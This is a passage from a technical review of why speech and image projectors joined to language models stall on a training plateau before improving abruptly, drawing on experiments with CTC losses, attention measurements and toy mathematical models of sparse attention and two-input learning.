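Lee and colleagues also removed the images at checkpoints from the plateau and found that the models were already benefiting from them. The models therefore weren't guessing from text alone during the plateau, and the sharp drop must have come from an improvement in how they used the images. This may be because Lee and colleagues started with a projector made for another LLM and adjusted it to suit the new one, so it could probably convey something about the image from the first step, whereas Ma and colleagues started their projectors from random weights.

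Lee and colleagues call the drop "grokking-like". The term "grokking" originally described small networks that memorised their training examples and only much later began to get unseen ones right. Here the training loss itself was stuck, so the resemblance is mostly the delay before improvement.

Two other image studies took measurements too far apart to detect a jump. *LatentLens* (2026) measured the share of image vectors inside an LLM that had a recognisable meaning at four points in the training of a connector. The share was about 12% at step 100. By step 1,000 it was 67% in the first two layers but 17% in the deeper ones, and by step 6,000 all layers were close to their final level. This order suggests that the vectors become meaningful at the LLM's input first, but the change in the deeper layers could have taken 50 steps or 5,000.

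*Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) trained projectors on different portions of 558,000 image–caption pairs, then trained the whole system further and tested it. Using 10% to 20% of the pairs gave most of the benefit, and results levelled off by 30% to 40%. The paper concludes that the projector learns only a coarse match, which later training refines. Each point on the curve is a finished system, so the curve can't show how quickly any one projector learned.

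### Comparison of the curves

Khurdula and colleagues' diffusion-based system also appears in the table because its token accuracy rose sharply after a plateau.

| Source | What was plotted | How often | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Next-token accuracy on training data | Interval not given | Fast rise, slow rise, then abrupt jump |
| Shi and colleagues, tuned encoder | Next-token accuracy on training data | Interval not given | Fast from the start |
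| Shi and colleagues, plain encoder | Next-token accuracy on training data | Interval not given | Slower, with a lower final level |
| Issam and colleagues, Qwen | Word error rate and translation score | Several training lengths up to 250,000 steps | Most of the gain in the first quarter |
| Issam and colleagues, Llama | Word error rate and translation score | Several training lengths up to 250,000 steps | Gradual |
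| Zhang and colleagues, after CTC stage | Loss over 4,000 steps | Interval not given | Fast from the start |
| Zhang and colleagues, no CTC stage | Loss over 4,000 steps | Interval not given | Much slower |
| Mohapatra and colleagues | Training curves for the 1,000-step second stage | Interval not given | Some instability, no jump reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Loss and character error rate while fine-tuning the LLM | Closely in the first 20 updates | At 0.0001, abrupt collapse, then recovery in two of three systems |
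| Khurdula and colleagues | Held-out token accuracy and loss | Four steps | Plateau, then sharp improvement |
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen3 | Training loss (images) | Often enough to time a 27-step drop | Plateau, then abrupt drop |
| Lee and colleagues, larger models | Training loss (images) | Interval not given | Smooth, no visible plateau |
| *LatentLens* | Share of image vectors with a recognisable meaning | Steps 100, 1,000, 6,000 and 12,000 | Early layers first; too sparse to judge |
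| *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* | Test scores of finished systems (images) | Several amounts of training data | Most of the gain from 10% to 20% of the data |

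## A speech model that ignored its audio until a second loss was added

Most of these groups published a curve without explaining its shape, but Khurdula and colleagues offer an explanation. Their system ignored the recordings for thousands of training steps, which they attribute to attention. In their account, the language model learned to disregard the speech vectors while these were still meaningless, which kept the projector from improving them. They report that training recovered once they added a CTC loss, whose corrections reach the projector without passing through attention.

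### A diffusion language model with an audio input

The LLM in this system, DiffusionGemma, has 26 billion parameters and predicts many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. It starts with up to 256 slots filled with random tokens. At each step it predicts every slot, keeps the high-confidence predictions and puts new random tokens in the other slots. It produces a transcript in about eight steps.

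DiffusionGemma accepts text, images and video but not sound. Khurdula and colleagues first fed it short pieces of the raw waveform without a speech encoder. The word error rate stayed near 94%, and the output was fluent text unrelated to the recordings. They then added Whisper-small's frozen encoder. Their projector has three convolutions (layers that combine neighbouring vectors), each halving the sequence length, so Whisper's 1,500 vectors become 188.

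They also put rank-16 LoRA adapters on the LLM's attention matrices so that it could learn to attend to the new input. The projector and adapters have 42.3 million parameters, 0.16% of the LLM's total.

Training began with two losses. For the first, a diffusion loss, the program replaces a random share of the transcript's tokens with random ones and scores the LLM on recovering the originals. The LLM can often infer these from the unchanged tokens, so in some batches the program replaces every token, which leaves the audio as the only source of information. The second loss is the usual next-token loss with teacher forcing, as in Ma and colleagues' runs.

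Both losses fell for a few hundred steps, then stayed flat for thousands, with the diffusion loss near 8 and the next-token loss around 4.5. Uniform guessing among DiffusionGemma's 262,144 tokens would give a loss of $\ln 262{,}144 \approx 12.5$, much higher than the 4.5 that Khurdula and colleagues call "close to chance". The LLM was evidently predicting from the text, as we would expect if the text-prior explanation is right.

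### How low attention could keep speech vectors uninformative

Consider a single attention layer. Let $u_t$ be the projector's vector number $t$, with key $k_t = W_K u_t$ and value $v_t = W_V u_t$. A text position $i$ receives the weighted sum $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}v_j$. Let $\delta_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $o_i$, the direction in which a change to $o_i$ raises the loss fastest. The chain rule gives

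$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial u_t} = \sum_i a_{it}\left[\,W_V^{\top}\delta_i + \frac{\delta_i\cdot(v_t-o_i)}{\sqrt d}\,W_K^{\top}q_i\right].$$

The first term in the brackets corrects the content of the speech vector, and Khurdula and colleagues give a simplified version of this term. The second corrects how much attention the vector receives. The attention weight $a_{it}$ multiplies both terms, so if attention to a vector falls from 1% to 0.01%, the correction becomes about 100 times smaller.

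At the start of training, the projector's weights are random, so its vectors carry no usable information. Attending more to vector $t$ lowers the loss only when $\delta_i\cdot(v_t-o_i)$ is negative. For a meaningless vector, the sign of this product varies from one recording to the next, and the noise tends to make predictions worse, so training reduces the attention. The projector then gets weaker corrections, its vectors stay meaningless, and nothing raises the attention again.

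A real LLM has many layers, but transcript positions can receive information about the recording only through attention, so every path from a speech vector to these two losses includes at least one attention weight.

The argument has two weak points. Softmax never makes an attention weight exactly zero, so a weak signal always gets through, which should produce a long plateau that eventually ends rather than a permanent stall. AdamW, the optimiser Khurdula and colleagues used, also partly compensates for small gradients by dividing each parameter's update by a running average of its recent gradient sizes. If every gradient became 100 times smaller, the updates would soon be nearly as large as before, so small gradients alone can't explain the stall. A better argument is that while the vectors are meaningless, corrections from different recordings point in different directions and mostly cancel.

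The argument may also apply less strongly to Ma and colleagues' runs because the LLM was frozen. Training LoRA adapters can make an LLM ignore speech vectors in general, but in those runs attention to the speech could fall only if the projector's vectors changed.

### Why the CTC correction does not depend on attention

For the CTC loss, Khurdula and colleagues multiply each speech vector directly by the LLM's frozen output matrix $W_U$, which normally converts the LLM's final vectors into a score for every token. Let $p_t$ be the resulting probabilities for vector $t$, and $\rho_t$ the probabilities that CTC calculates for the same position once it knows the transcript. Then

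$$\frac{\partial\,\text{CTC loss}}{\partial u_t} = W_U^{\top}(p_t-\rho_t).$$

There is no attention weight in this formula, because the vectors never enter the LLM's layers.

The earlier example of the word "at" shows where $\rho_t$ comes from. Suppose an untrained system gives "a", "t" and the blank a probability of one third each at all three frames. The five valid paths (aat, att, at–, a–t and –at) are then equally likely, and $\rho_t$ is the share of them that have each symbol at frame $t$:

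| Frame | "a" | "t" | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

At the first frame, "a" has a probability of 33% and a target of 80%, so the correction raises its score and lowers the other two. At the last frame, it raises the score of "t". The projector thus gets a useful correction from the first step, with information about the order of the letters.

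In DiffusionGemma, the output matrix is also the table of input vectors, so the CTC loss pulls each speech vector towards the LLM's input vector for a piece of the transcript. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that this is a stricter goal than transcription needs.

### Measurements from the run with CTC

This loss fell from 24 to 8.6 in about 300 steps after Khurdula and colleagues added it, and they write that it broke the deadlock "in a few hundred steps". In the run with CTC, their measurements on held-out recordings show a slower recovery. The last two columns give the average change per 100 steps since the previous measurement.

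| Step | Next-token loss | Token accuracy | Fall in loss | Rise in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.01 | 42% | – | – |
| 300 | 4.62 | 44% | 0.14 | 0.7 points |
| 900 | 4.45 | 50% | 0.03 | 1.0 point |
| 2,808 | 0.34 | 85% | 0.22 | 1.8 points |

At step 900 the next-token loss was 4.45, barely below where the run without CTC had stalled. So the CTC loss did not prevent a plateau, and if it ended one, it took more than 900 steps to do so.

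Khurdula and colleagues write that loss and accuracy then "both move sharply", but they report nothing between steps 900 and 2,808. Over that gap, the loss fell about eight times as fast as over the previous 600 steps, while accuracy rose less than twice as fast. These numbers would fit either a jump lasting 50 steps or a steady improvement over the whole gap.

The held-out set had about 32 recordings, or roughly 1,300 tokens at 40 tokens each. With that many tokens, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of at least 1.4 percentage points, so the rise from 42% to 44% could be noise. The rise from 50% to 85% is too large to be noise.

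It is also unclear how much training each row reflects. Khurdula and colleagues label step 2,808 as epoch 2 and report using 8 recordings per update. At that rate, 2,808 steps cover 22,464 recordings, less than one pass through the 28,539 in LibriSpeech's 100-hour subset. They may have used larger batches or fewer recordings in this run.

At 0.4 epochs (about step 560 or step 1,430, depending on which figures are right), they checked what the speech vectors contained by multiplying them by the output matrix and taking the top token at each position. This gave a list of common words in order of frequency, such as "the of to he", with no relation to the recording. The CTC loss was falling steadily at this stage, so the model must have reduced it largely by learning how common each word is.

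The CTC correction doesn't depend on attention, yet the projector still took hundreds of steps to learn anything beyond word frequencies. Part of the plateau may be the time a projector needs to learn which sounds belong to which words. Until then, attending to the speech doesn't help the LLM, so low attention would be a result of the plateau rather than its cause.

The system's own transcripts improved over a longer period. Their word error rate on 100 recordings fell from roughly 90% early in training to about 50%, then 14.6%, and finally 6.6% after ten epochs. Replacing Whisper-small with the much stronger Whisper-large-v3 made little difference with the same amount of training data. By contrast, Ma and colleagues found that accuracy jumps earlier with better encoders, though Khurdula and colleagues don't report when the Whisper-large-v3 system began to use its audio.

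Khurdula and colleagues' evidence that the CTC loss was necessary is informal. They noticed the stall during development and state that it was not a controlled comparison. The run without CTC may also have been too short. At 8 recordings per step, 2,000 steps cover 16,000 recordings, about as many as Ma and colleagues' fastest reported run needed before its jump. The slowest needed about 400,000, which would take 50,000 steps at this batch size. Khurdula and colleagues also don't report any measurements of attention or gradient size, so their account of the mechanism is based on the equations.

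### Training with and without CTC in other systems

Ma and colleagues' systems learned to transcribe with the next-token loss alone, so a projector doesn't always need CTC. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) supports this by comparing an ordinary two-layer projector with an adapter that uses CTC probabilities to mix the LLM's word vectors. The CTC adapter lowered error rates by an average of 9.1%, for example from 14.93% to 13.46% on speech about consumer goods. But the model clearly used the audio even with the ordinary projector.

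The placement of the CTC loss seems to matter. Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Speech*, added one to the speech encoder's output in all their systems. When they tried one on the LLM's outputs at the speech positions, results got worse.

The best controlled comparison predates LLMs. Kim, Hori and Watanabe (2016), in *Joint CTC-Attention based End-to-End Speech Recognition using Multi-task Learning*, trained the same kind of recogniser with and without CTC. Its decoder used attention to choose which part of the recording to transcribe next, and the combined loss was

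$$\lambda\,\text{CTC loss} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{next-character loss}.$$

Plots for one noisy recording show that the model's attention followed the spoken words in order by the fifth epoch of training with CTC, but still didn't by the ninth epoch without it.

The final difference was smaller. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the character error rate on the noisy test set was 45.0%, compared with 47.6% without CTC. For a recogniser trained on 15 hours of clean speech, the rates were 14.5% with CTC and 17.0% without. CTC therefore helped the recogniser learn sooner and somewhat better, but was not necessary for learning.

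Kim and colleagues explain the benefit of the CTC loss differently from Khurdula and colleagues. CTC only allows paths that follow the order of the transcript, whereas attention can initially fall anywhere in the recording. Adding a CTC loss imposes this order and also provides a correction that doesn't depend on attention, so Kim and colleagues' experiment can't separate the two explanations. Their decoder also lacked an LLM's strong text prior.

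### Attention to audio in trained models

If Khurdula and colleagues are right, attention to the audio should be very low during the plateau and rise when the system begins to transcribe. No one has published the measurements of attention during projector training that would test this directly, but several groups have measured attention in finished models.

*AudioTETRIS* (Sajid, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren, 2026) examined Qwen2-Audio, a model for speech and other sounds, on LibriSpeech. Audio made up 85% of the input and received 77% of the attention in the early layers, 47% in the middle layers and 41% in the late ones. But much of the early attention is between audio positions, and the feedback argument is about attention from text positions to audio.

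In *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs*, Park, Li and Qiu (2026) measured the second kind in Qwen3-Omni-30B. At the second layer, text positions gave 16.2% of their attention to audio, compared with 3.6% to images in a separate test. A trained model can therefore give audio a substantial share of its attention, but this doesn't show whether the share was ever close to zero.

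Attention also varies with depth. *PAL* (Alex, Suharitdamrong and colleagues, 2026) gave an LLM both a full sequence of audio vectors and a summary a third as long. The full sequence got most of its attention in the early layers, but the summary's share grew in later ones. Accuracy on a test of audio understanding fell from 66.3% to 61.5% without the full sequence and to 61.4% without the summary.

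Averaging attention over layers and heads could miss the start of grounding, because a few heads could begin to follow the speech while the average hardly changed. In a trained speech recogniser, *Compress the Cache, Not the Speech Embedding* (2026) found diffuse attention at layer 4, but by layer 27 each transcript token attended mainly to the sound it transcribed. *AudioKV* (2026) identifies particular heads that do this consistently.

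High attention to audio doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, asked Qwen2.5-Omni to describe videos. In the first six layers, 40% to 50% of the attention from its output tokens went to audio, but almost none did in later layers. When the soundtrack came from a different video, the model mostly described the visuals. Its descriptions scored only 23% for accuracy about the sounds, although its internal vectors contained enough information to score 61%.

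Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, also warn that attention shares don't measure causal importance. They found that in Qwen2-Audio's last two layers, an average text token got 1.2 times as much attention as an average audio token. When they repeated the audio vectors ten times, which added no information, the ratio rose to 8.7. A longer speech sequence might therefore make the feedback problem worse, because each vector starts with less attention. This would fit Khurdula and colleagues' finding that the word error rate rose to 44.7% when they gave the LLM more speech vectors per second.

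Experiments that change attention directly give better evidence that it matters. In *Pay More Attention To Audio*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) increased the attention scores for audio by 10% in the middle layers of trained models, without retraining them. Accuracy on an audio understanding test rose from 71.1% to 73.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 59.4% to 64.8% for Qwen2-Audio. But the same change in Qwen2.5-Omni's early layers reduced accuracy to 0.9%.

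Two studies look at attention during training, but neither covers a projector's plateau. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found that fine-tuning creates attention sinks, positions that attract a lot of attention despite carrying little meaning. These include the markers before and after the audio, so counting them as audio would overstate how much the LLM attends to the speech.

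In *Escape the Language Prior*, Xiao, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied a model that writes out its reasoning about a recording. The model's attention to the audio fell to nearly zero as the reasoning grew longer, so they added a training penalty of $-\ln(a+\varepsilon)$, where $a$ is the share of attention on the audio and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. For a single attention head, ignoring $\varepsilon$, the penalty changes at a rate of $-(1-a)$ as all the audio scores rise together. This rate is close to −1 when attention to the audio is near zero, so the penalty still gives a strong correction when the one from the ordinary training loss almost disappears.

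Researchers could test Khurdula and colleagues' explanation by training a transcription system with the same penalty in place of CTC. If low attention causes the plateau, the penalty should shorten it. If the projector mainly needs time to learn which sounds belong to which words, forcing the LLM to attend to the projector's vectors should make little difference.

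## Mathematical models of a plateau followed by a fast rise

In Khurdula and colleagues' account, low attention and uninformative speech vectors sustain each other. The same kind of dependence can also end a plateau abruptly, because a small improvement in one part speeds up improvement in the other. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues derive such a jump from two equations in *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025). Other theorists study networks with two sources of information. These networks often learn to use one source, pause, and then learn to use the other. Neither theory was developed for a speech encoder joined to an LLM, so any comparison with speech training is an inference.

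### Finding one position among many

In Zucchet and colleagues' task, a model receives $T$ vectors, each made of $d$ random numbers. The correct answer depends only on the last vector:

$$y^* = W^* x_T,$$

where $W^*$ is a fixed $d \times d$ matrix. The model has to learn both which vector matters and how to map it to the answer. Its output is

$$y = W\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t x_t,$$

where $W$ is its own trainable matrix and the attention weights $\alpha_t$ come from one trainable score per position. In an ordinary transformer the scores depend on what the vectors contain. Here they are free parameters, which makes the mathematics manageable.

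Training reduces the squared error, which has no top-guess threshold.

At the start $W$ is zero and all positions have the same score. If training also proceeds in infinitely small steps without sampling noise, two numbers describe the whole model. The mapping weight $w$ measures how far $W$ has moved towards $W^*$, from 0 at the start to $\sqrt d$ at the end. The attention difference $\Delta a$ is the last position's score minus the score of any other position. The last position then receives attention

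$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+(T-1)e^{-\Delta a}},$$

which starts at $1/T$, and each of the others receives $\beta=(1-\alpha)/(T-1)$. Let $G=\sqrt d-\alpha w$ be the gap that training still has to close. Writing a dot for the rate of change during training, the equations are

$$\dot w=\frac1d\bigl[\alpha G-(1-\alpha)\beta w\bigr],$$

$$\dot{\Delta a}=\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)w}{d}\bigl[G+\beta w\bigr].$$

The first term in each bracket comes from the relevant vector and the second from the irrelevant ones. The noise in the irrelevant vectors slows the growth of $w$ and causes training to shift attention away from them.

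When $w=0$, the right-hand side of the second equation is zero. The matrix turns every vector into zero, so moving attention would not change the output or the error, and attention stays where it is. The matrix can start to improve immediately, but only slowly, because the relevant vector makes up just $1/T$ of the mixture it receives. Once $w$ is above zero, attention starts to shift toward the relevant vector. This increases the vector's share of the mixture, so $w$ grows faster, which in turn speeds up the shift in attention.

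### How long the plateau lasts

Near the starting point, for large $T$ and $d$, the equations simplify to

$$\begin{pmatrix}\dot w\\ \dot{\Delta a}\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}\lambda\\0\end{pmatrix}
+\begin{pmatrix}0&\lambda\\ \lambda&0\end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix}w\\ \Delta a\end{pmatrix},
\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{T\sqrt d}.$$

The zeros on the diagonal mean that neither quantity feeds its own growth. Each grows only through the other, apart from the constant push that $w$ gets at the start. The solution is

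$$w=\sinh(\lambda t),\qquad \Delta a=\cosh(\lambda t)-1,$$

and both eventually grow like $e^{\lambda t}$. Substituting these into the loss gives

$$\text{loss}\approx\tfrac12\bigl(1-\lambda\sinh(2\lambda t)\bigr).$$

The loss has fallen by a share $\varepsilon$ of its initial value when $\lambda\sinh(2\lambda t)=\varepsilon$, so the escape time is

$$t_\varepsilon=\frac{T\sqrt d}{2}\,\operatorname{arcsinh}(\varepsilon T\sqrt d)\approx\frac{T\sqrt d}{2}\ln(2\varepsilon T\sqrt d).$$

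The $T$ belongs outside the square root because the matrix's growth rate is $1/(T\sqrt d)$. Doubling the number of positions therefore roughly doubles the wait, instead of lengthening it by 41%. Zucchet and colleagues include the 2 inside the logarithm in their appendix but not in their main text. The appendix is right, though the two versions differ by only about 8% for $T=512$, $d=64$ and $\varepsilon=0.8$.

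They also simulated the full equations and fitted a power law to the time at which the loss reached a fifth of its initial value. With $B$ as the number of times the relevant vector appears in the input, the law is

$$t_{\text{plateau}}=1.51\,T^{0.99}B^{-0.99}d^{0.49}.$$

The exponents are almost exactly those of $T\sqrt d$, with no sign of a logarithm. The logarithm turns out to be a by-product of the linear approximation, which breaks down before the jump. Attention doesn't grow in proportion to $\Delta a$. For most of the plateau it is close to $e^{\Delta a}/T$, so the main terms are

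$$\dot w=\lambda e^{\Delta a},\qquad \dot{\Delta a}=\lambda w e^{\Delta a}.$$

Dividing the second by the first gives $d(\Delta a)/dw=w$, and hence $\Delta a=w^2/2$. The total wait is then

$$\frac1\lambda\int_0^\infty e^{-w^2/2}\,dw=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;T\sqrt d\approx1.25\,T\sqrt d.$$

This estimate is close to the fitted law, whereas the linear formula gives a time about three times too long:

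| $T$ | $d$ | $B$ | Linear formula | $1.25\,T\sqrt d/B$ | Fitted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 64 | 1 | 18,000 | 5,130 | 5,570 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 1 | 38,800 | 10,270 | 11,070 |
| 512 | 256 | 1 | 38,800 | 10,270 | 10,990 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 2 | 18,000 | 5,130 | 5,570 |

Times are measured in continuous training time, which is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Under the fitted law, doubling $T$ makes the plateau 1.99 times as long, and quadrupling $d$ makes it 1.97 times as long.

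The better approximation also shows how late the visible change comes. For $T=512$ and $d=64$:

| $w$ | Share of the wait already over | Attention to the relevant vector | Loss compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2% | 100% |
| 1 | 68% | 0.3% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 95% | 1.4% | 99% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 15% | 89% |

So the loss falls by only 1% during the first 95% of the wait, although $w$ and $\Delta a$ increase the whole time. The jump therefore needs no new mechanism to start it. Anyone able to measure $w$ could predict the jump long before it appeared in the loss.

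Zucchet and colleagues compared the two-number description with ordinary training in small random batches. They set $T$ and $d$ to 256 and started $W$ from random values instead of zero. The loss, attention and mapping weight followed the equations closely across five seeds.

### Why repetition shortens the wait

If the relevant vector appears $B$ times in the input, uniform attention already gives it a share of $B/T$. The corrections to both the mapping and the attention scores are then $B$ times as large, so $\lambda$ becomes $B/(T\sqrt d)$. Doubling both $T$ and $B$ leaves $\lambda$ unchanged, which is why the last row of the first table matches the first row.

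The other kind of repetition is across training examples. Suppose that with probability $p$ the relevant vector is one particular vector, and otherwise it is random as before. The model then learns to map the common vector first. Even that partial mapping makes attention to the right position worthwhile, and the extra attention speeds up learning for all the other vectors. The predicted wait is proportional to

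$$\frac{T\sqrt d}{\sqrt{p^2d+(1-p)^2}}.$$

With $d=64$, repeating one vector in 10% of examples shortens the plateau by about 17%, and repeating it in half of them cuts the plateau to a quarter of its length. In simulations, Zucchet and colleagues still found the benefit when they measured the loss on data without repetition. But the benefit is temporary, and learning is slower in the long run because the model gets less training on the rarer directions. In larger models, too much repetition also causes overfitting.

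### From the two equations to transformers

Zucchet and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer on a harder version of the task. The relevant vector could be anywhere in the input, and an extra number marked it. The loss still fell sharply after a plateau, but the fitted law changed to

$$0.76\,d^{1.29}\,T^{0.80}B^{-0.80}\ \text{steps}.$$

Doubling $T$ now lengthens the plateau by a factor of 1.74, and quadrupling $d$ lengthens it by a factor of six. These effects have the same directions as in the equations but different sizes.

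Adam, a close relative of the AdamW optimiser used in the speech runs, ended the plateau up to almost 100 times sooner than plain gradient descent on the hardest versions. It also made the plateau's length less sensitive to $T$, with an exponent of 0.57 instead of 1.07 in a one-layer model. When the relevant vector was always in the same place, the exponent fell to about 0.3, presumably because the model could learn a position instead of recognising the marker.

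The size of the transformer had little effect on the length of the plateau. Doubling the number of layers lengthened it by about 4%, and doubling the number of attention heads lengthened it by about 12%. Zucchet and colleagues did not retune the learning rate for each size, so these small effects may be partly due to a poorly chosen rate.

Zucchet and colleagues also tried a task closer to what language models do. The input lists pairs of symbols, then repeats the first symbol of one pair, and the model must supply its partner. Transformers usually solve this in two steps: one attention layer joins each symbol to the one before it, and a later layer finds the matching pair. The plateau's length grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made it almost five times as long. They suggest that the exponent is high because the model must learn two attention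 patterns, each of which is useless without the other. Accuracy still jumped only once, and both patterns formed at the same time. Repeating symbols within the list sped up the jump by up to a factor of four, and repetition across examples by a factor of two.

A single jump therefore doesn't imply a single missing component. Zucchet and colleagues point out that networks without attention can also show this behaviour when two consecutive layers have to learn together, because each layer's correction is multiplied by the other layer's weights. In a speech system, these could be the two layers of the projector.

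### Two inputs that predict the same answer

A model that transcribes speech has two useful inputs, the recording and the preceding words, whereas the task above has only one, hidden among useless ones. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) propose in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* that networks with two inputs are "greedy", meaning that they come to rely on whichever input they learn from faster and then stop learning from the other.

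Wu and colleagues measured how much a network relies on each input, using a method similar to scoring a speech model with and without its recording. They trained networks with one branch for each input and connections between the branches, then replaced what one branch received from the other with its average over the training data. In a network that recognises hand gestures from colour and depth images, cutting off the depth information reduced the colour branch's accuracy by 63%, while cutting off the colour information reduced the depth branch's accuracy by only 1%. They made networks use both inputs more evenly by tracking how fast each part was learning and giving more training to the neglected one, which improved results on three datasets.

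A small linear network shows where the pause comes from. Fernando, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization*, work through a two-layer example from earlier theory, which is easiest to follow with one number per input. Let the network predict

$$\hat y=u_1^2x_1+u_2^2x_2,$$

where each $u$ is squared because each input passes through two layers that start with equal weights. Let both inputs have variance 1, let $r$ be the correlation between them, and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be their covariances with the answer, with $c_1>c_2$. Training on squared error gives

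$$\dot u_1=u_1(c_1-u_1^2-ru_2^2),\qquad
\dot u_2=u_2(c_2-u_2^2-ru_1^2).$$

Both weights start at a tiny value $u_0$ and grow exponentially. The first becomes large at about

$$t_1=\frac{\ln(1/u_0)}{c_1}.$$

By then $u_1^2$ is close to $c_1$, and the growth rate of the second weight has dropped from $c_2$ to $c_2-rc_1$. The first input now accounts for part of what the second could have explained, and only the remainder still produces a correction. The second weight still has most of its growth ahead of it, which takes a further

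$$t_2-t_1=\frac{(1-c_2/c_1)\ln(1/u_0)}{c_2-rc_1}.$$

During this pause the loss barely changes, then falls again. If $c_1=1$ and $c_2=0.8$, the network learns the second input 25% later than the first when the two are uncorrelated, 67% later when $r=0.5$, and five times as late when $r=0.75$. As $r$ approaches 0.8, the wait grows without limit, because at 0.8 the second input no longer adds anything.

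The pause between learning the first input and learning the second is longer when the inputs overlap more, when the second is much less closely tied to the answer than the first, and when the weights start smaller. In deeper linear networks, the pause is also longer when the two inputs meet at a later layer, because the second input's own layers still have to grow from small values, while the layers after the meeting point already grew as the network learned the first input. If the network has enough parameters to fit its training examples from the first input alone, no error remains, and it may never learn the second.

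The network can learn the less useful input first if that input varies more, because the larger variation produces larger corrections. Fernando and colleagues call this "superficial modality preference", a term they take from the earlier theory. For example, if two independent inputs have variances 4 and 1 and the answer is $0.3x_1+x_2$, their covariances with the answer are 1.2 and 1, so the network learns $x_1$ first. But $x_1$ contributes only 0.36 to the answer's variance, while $x_2$ contributes 1.

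Fernando and colleagues give each input its own prediction and add the loss of whichever is further behind. In the small network, such a loss has no $ru_1^2$ term, so the second input keeps its original growth rate $c_2$ while the network learns the first. The CTC loss in Khurdula and colleagues' system is similar because it scores the speech vectors without using the preceding words. In the equations, a loss for the second input alone removes the interference from the first, but the second weight still has to grow from a tiny starting value. This may explain why adding the CTC loss didn't produce instant progress.

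### When one input has a head start

In these equations, the model starts without having learned to use either input. A speech system starts with an LLM that can already predict text from the preceding words, but the system still has to learn to use the speech. Such a head start can stop a model from ever learning to use the other input.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives an example from robotics. Researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, after adding a cue to every training frame. The cue alone was enough to identify the task, but the model hadn't learned to use it after 15,005 steps. The model could already read the instruction, which gave the same information. The paper compares this with a result in *Modality Competition* (2022), a mathematical analysis of networks trained on two inputs together.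 In that result, the network learns whichever input reduces the loss first and fails to learn the other.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a milder version, "vision laziness". When researchers introduced images later in a language model's pretraining, its visual components changed less and it relied more on language. Training on text and images together from an early stage worked better. But knowing language didn't itself hinder visual learning. In another experiment, models given the same amount of visual data understood images better when they also got more text, up to 200 billion extra tokens. When images are introduced seems to matter more than how much text the model gets, although the runs with more text were also longer overall.

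*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) argues that joining networks pretrained on different kinds of input yields representations that miss information present only in the combination. Its experiments used pairs or sets of images of the same scene, so applying this claim to text and sound is an extrapolation. Some LLM-based speech recognisers get only 2% or 3% of words wrong, which suggests that joining networks after pretraining works well enough for transcription, where most of the information the system needs is in the recording.

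In the robot example, the instruction contained all the information in the new cue, so ignoring the cue did no harm. In transcription, however, an LLM can't predict the whole transcript from the preceding words. If text alone gives an accuracy of 40% to 50%, about half the tokens still produce large errors that only the recording can correct. The two-input theory then predicts a long plateau rather than a permanent failure, which fits runs in which accuracy eventually jumped.

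The linear network matches the first part of the curve less well. Its loss first falls because it learns the first input. In Ma and colleagues' runs, the LLM had already learned to predict text, so the early rise in accuracy to about 40% would have to come from something else, such as the projector learning to stop disrupting the LLM's predictions.

### How well the attention theory fits speech

Zucchet and colleagues' model can learn its attention scores directly, whereas in Ma and colleagues' system, with its frozen LLM, attention can change only through the projector. This matters because the equations give no jump when attention can't move. Fix it at $1/T$, and even the best possible matrix reduces the loss by only a share of about $1/T$. Fix it on the right position, and

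$$\dot w=\frac{\sqrt d-w}{d},$$

so learning is fastest at the start and there is no plateau.

The feedback could still operate through the projector, whose output determines both the key and the value of each speech vector. If a slightly informative vector also becomes slightly easier for the LLM's existing queries to match, its key and value can improve together. But the same projector weights determine both, and nobody has written down the equations for that case.

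The effect of sequence length is easier to compare. The LLM gets 300 speech vectors with Whisper's padding and an average of about 123 with WavLM. Under the toy model's law, the longer sequence should delay the jump by a factor of 2.4. The exponent of 0.80 from the two-layer transformer gives a factor of 2.0. Yet accuracy jumped early with both Whisper Large and WavLM Large.

This doesn't refute the theory, since Whisper Large is also one of the better encoders, and its good vectors could make up for a longer search. The padding may also differ from the irrelevant vectors in the equations, which are random and all different. Vectors for silence resemble one another, so a projector that learns to make one of them harmless also makes most of the others harmless. A cleaner comparison would keep WavLM Large and add silence to its recordings.

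Even the useful vectors don't correspond exactly to $T$ and $B$. At ten vectors per second, a spoken word spans three or four of them, which acts like repetition within the input. Each token also depends on a different part of the recording, whereas the relevant position in the toy model is always the same. But a pretrained LLM already has attention heads that find and copy material from earlier in its input, so it may have far less to learn about which positions to attend to.

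Interpreting $d$ as vector width fits only some of the results. Whisper Large's vectors are the widest in its family and 2.5 times as wide as Whisper-base's, so accuracy should have jumped among the last with this encoder, but it jumped among the first. Accuracy did jump earlier with TinyLLaMA-Chat and Phi-2, whose input vectors are narrower than those of the 7-billion-parameter models, although these LLMs differ in much besides width.

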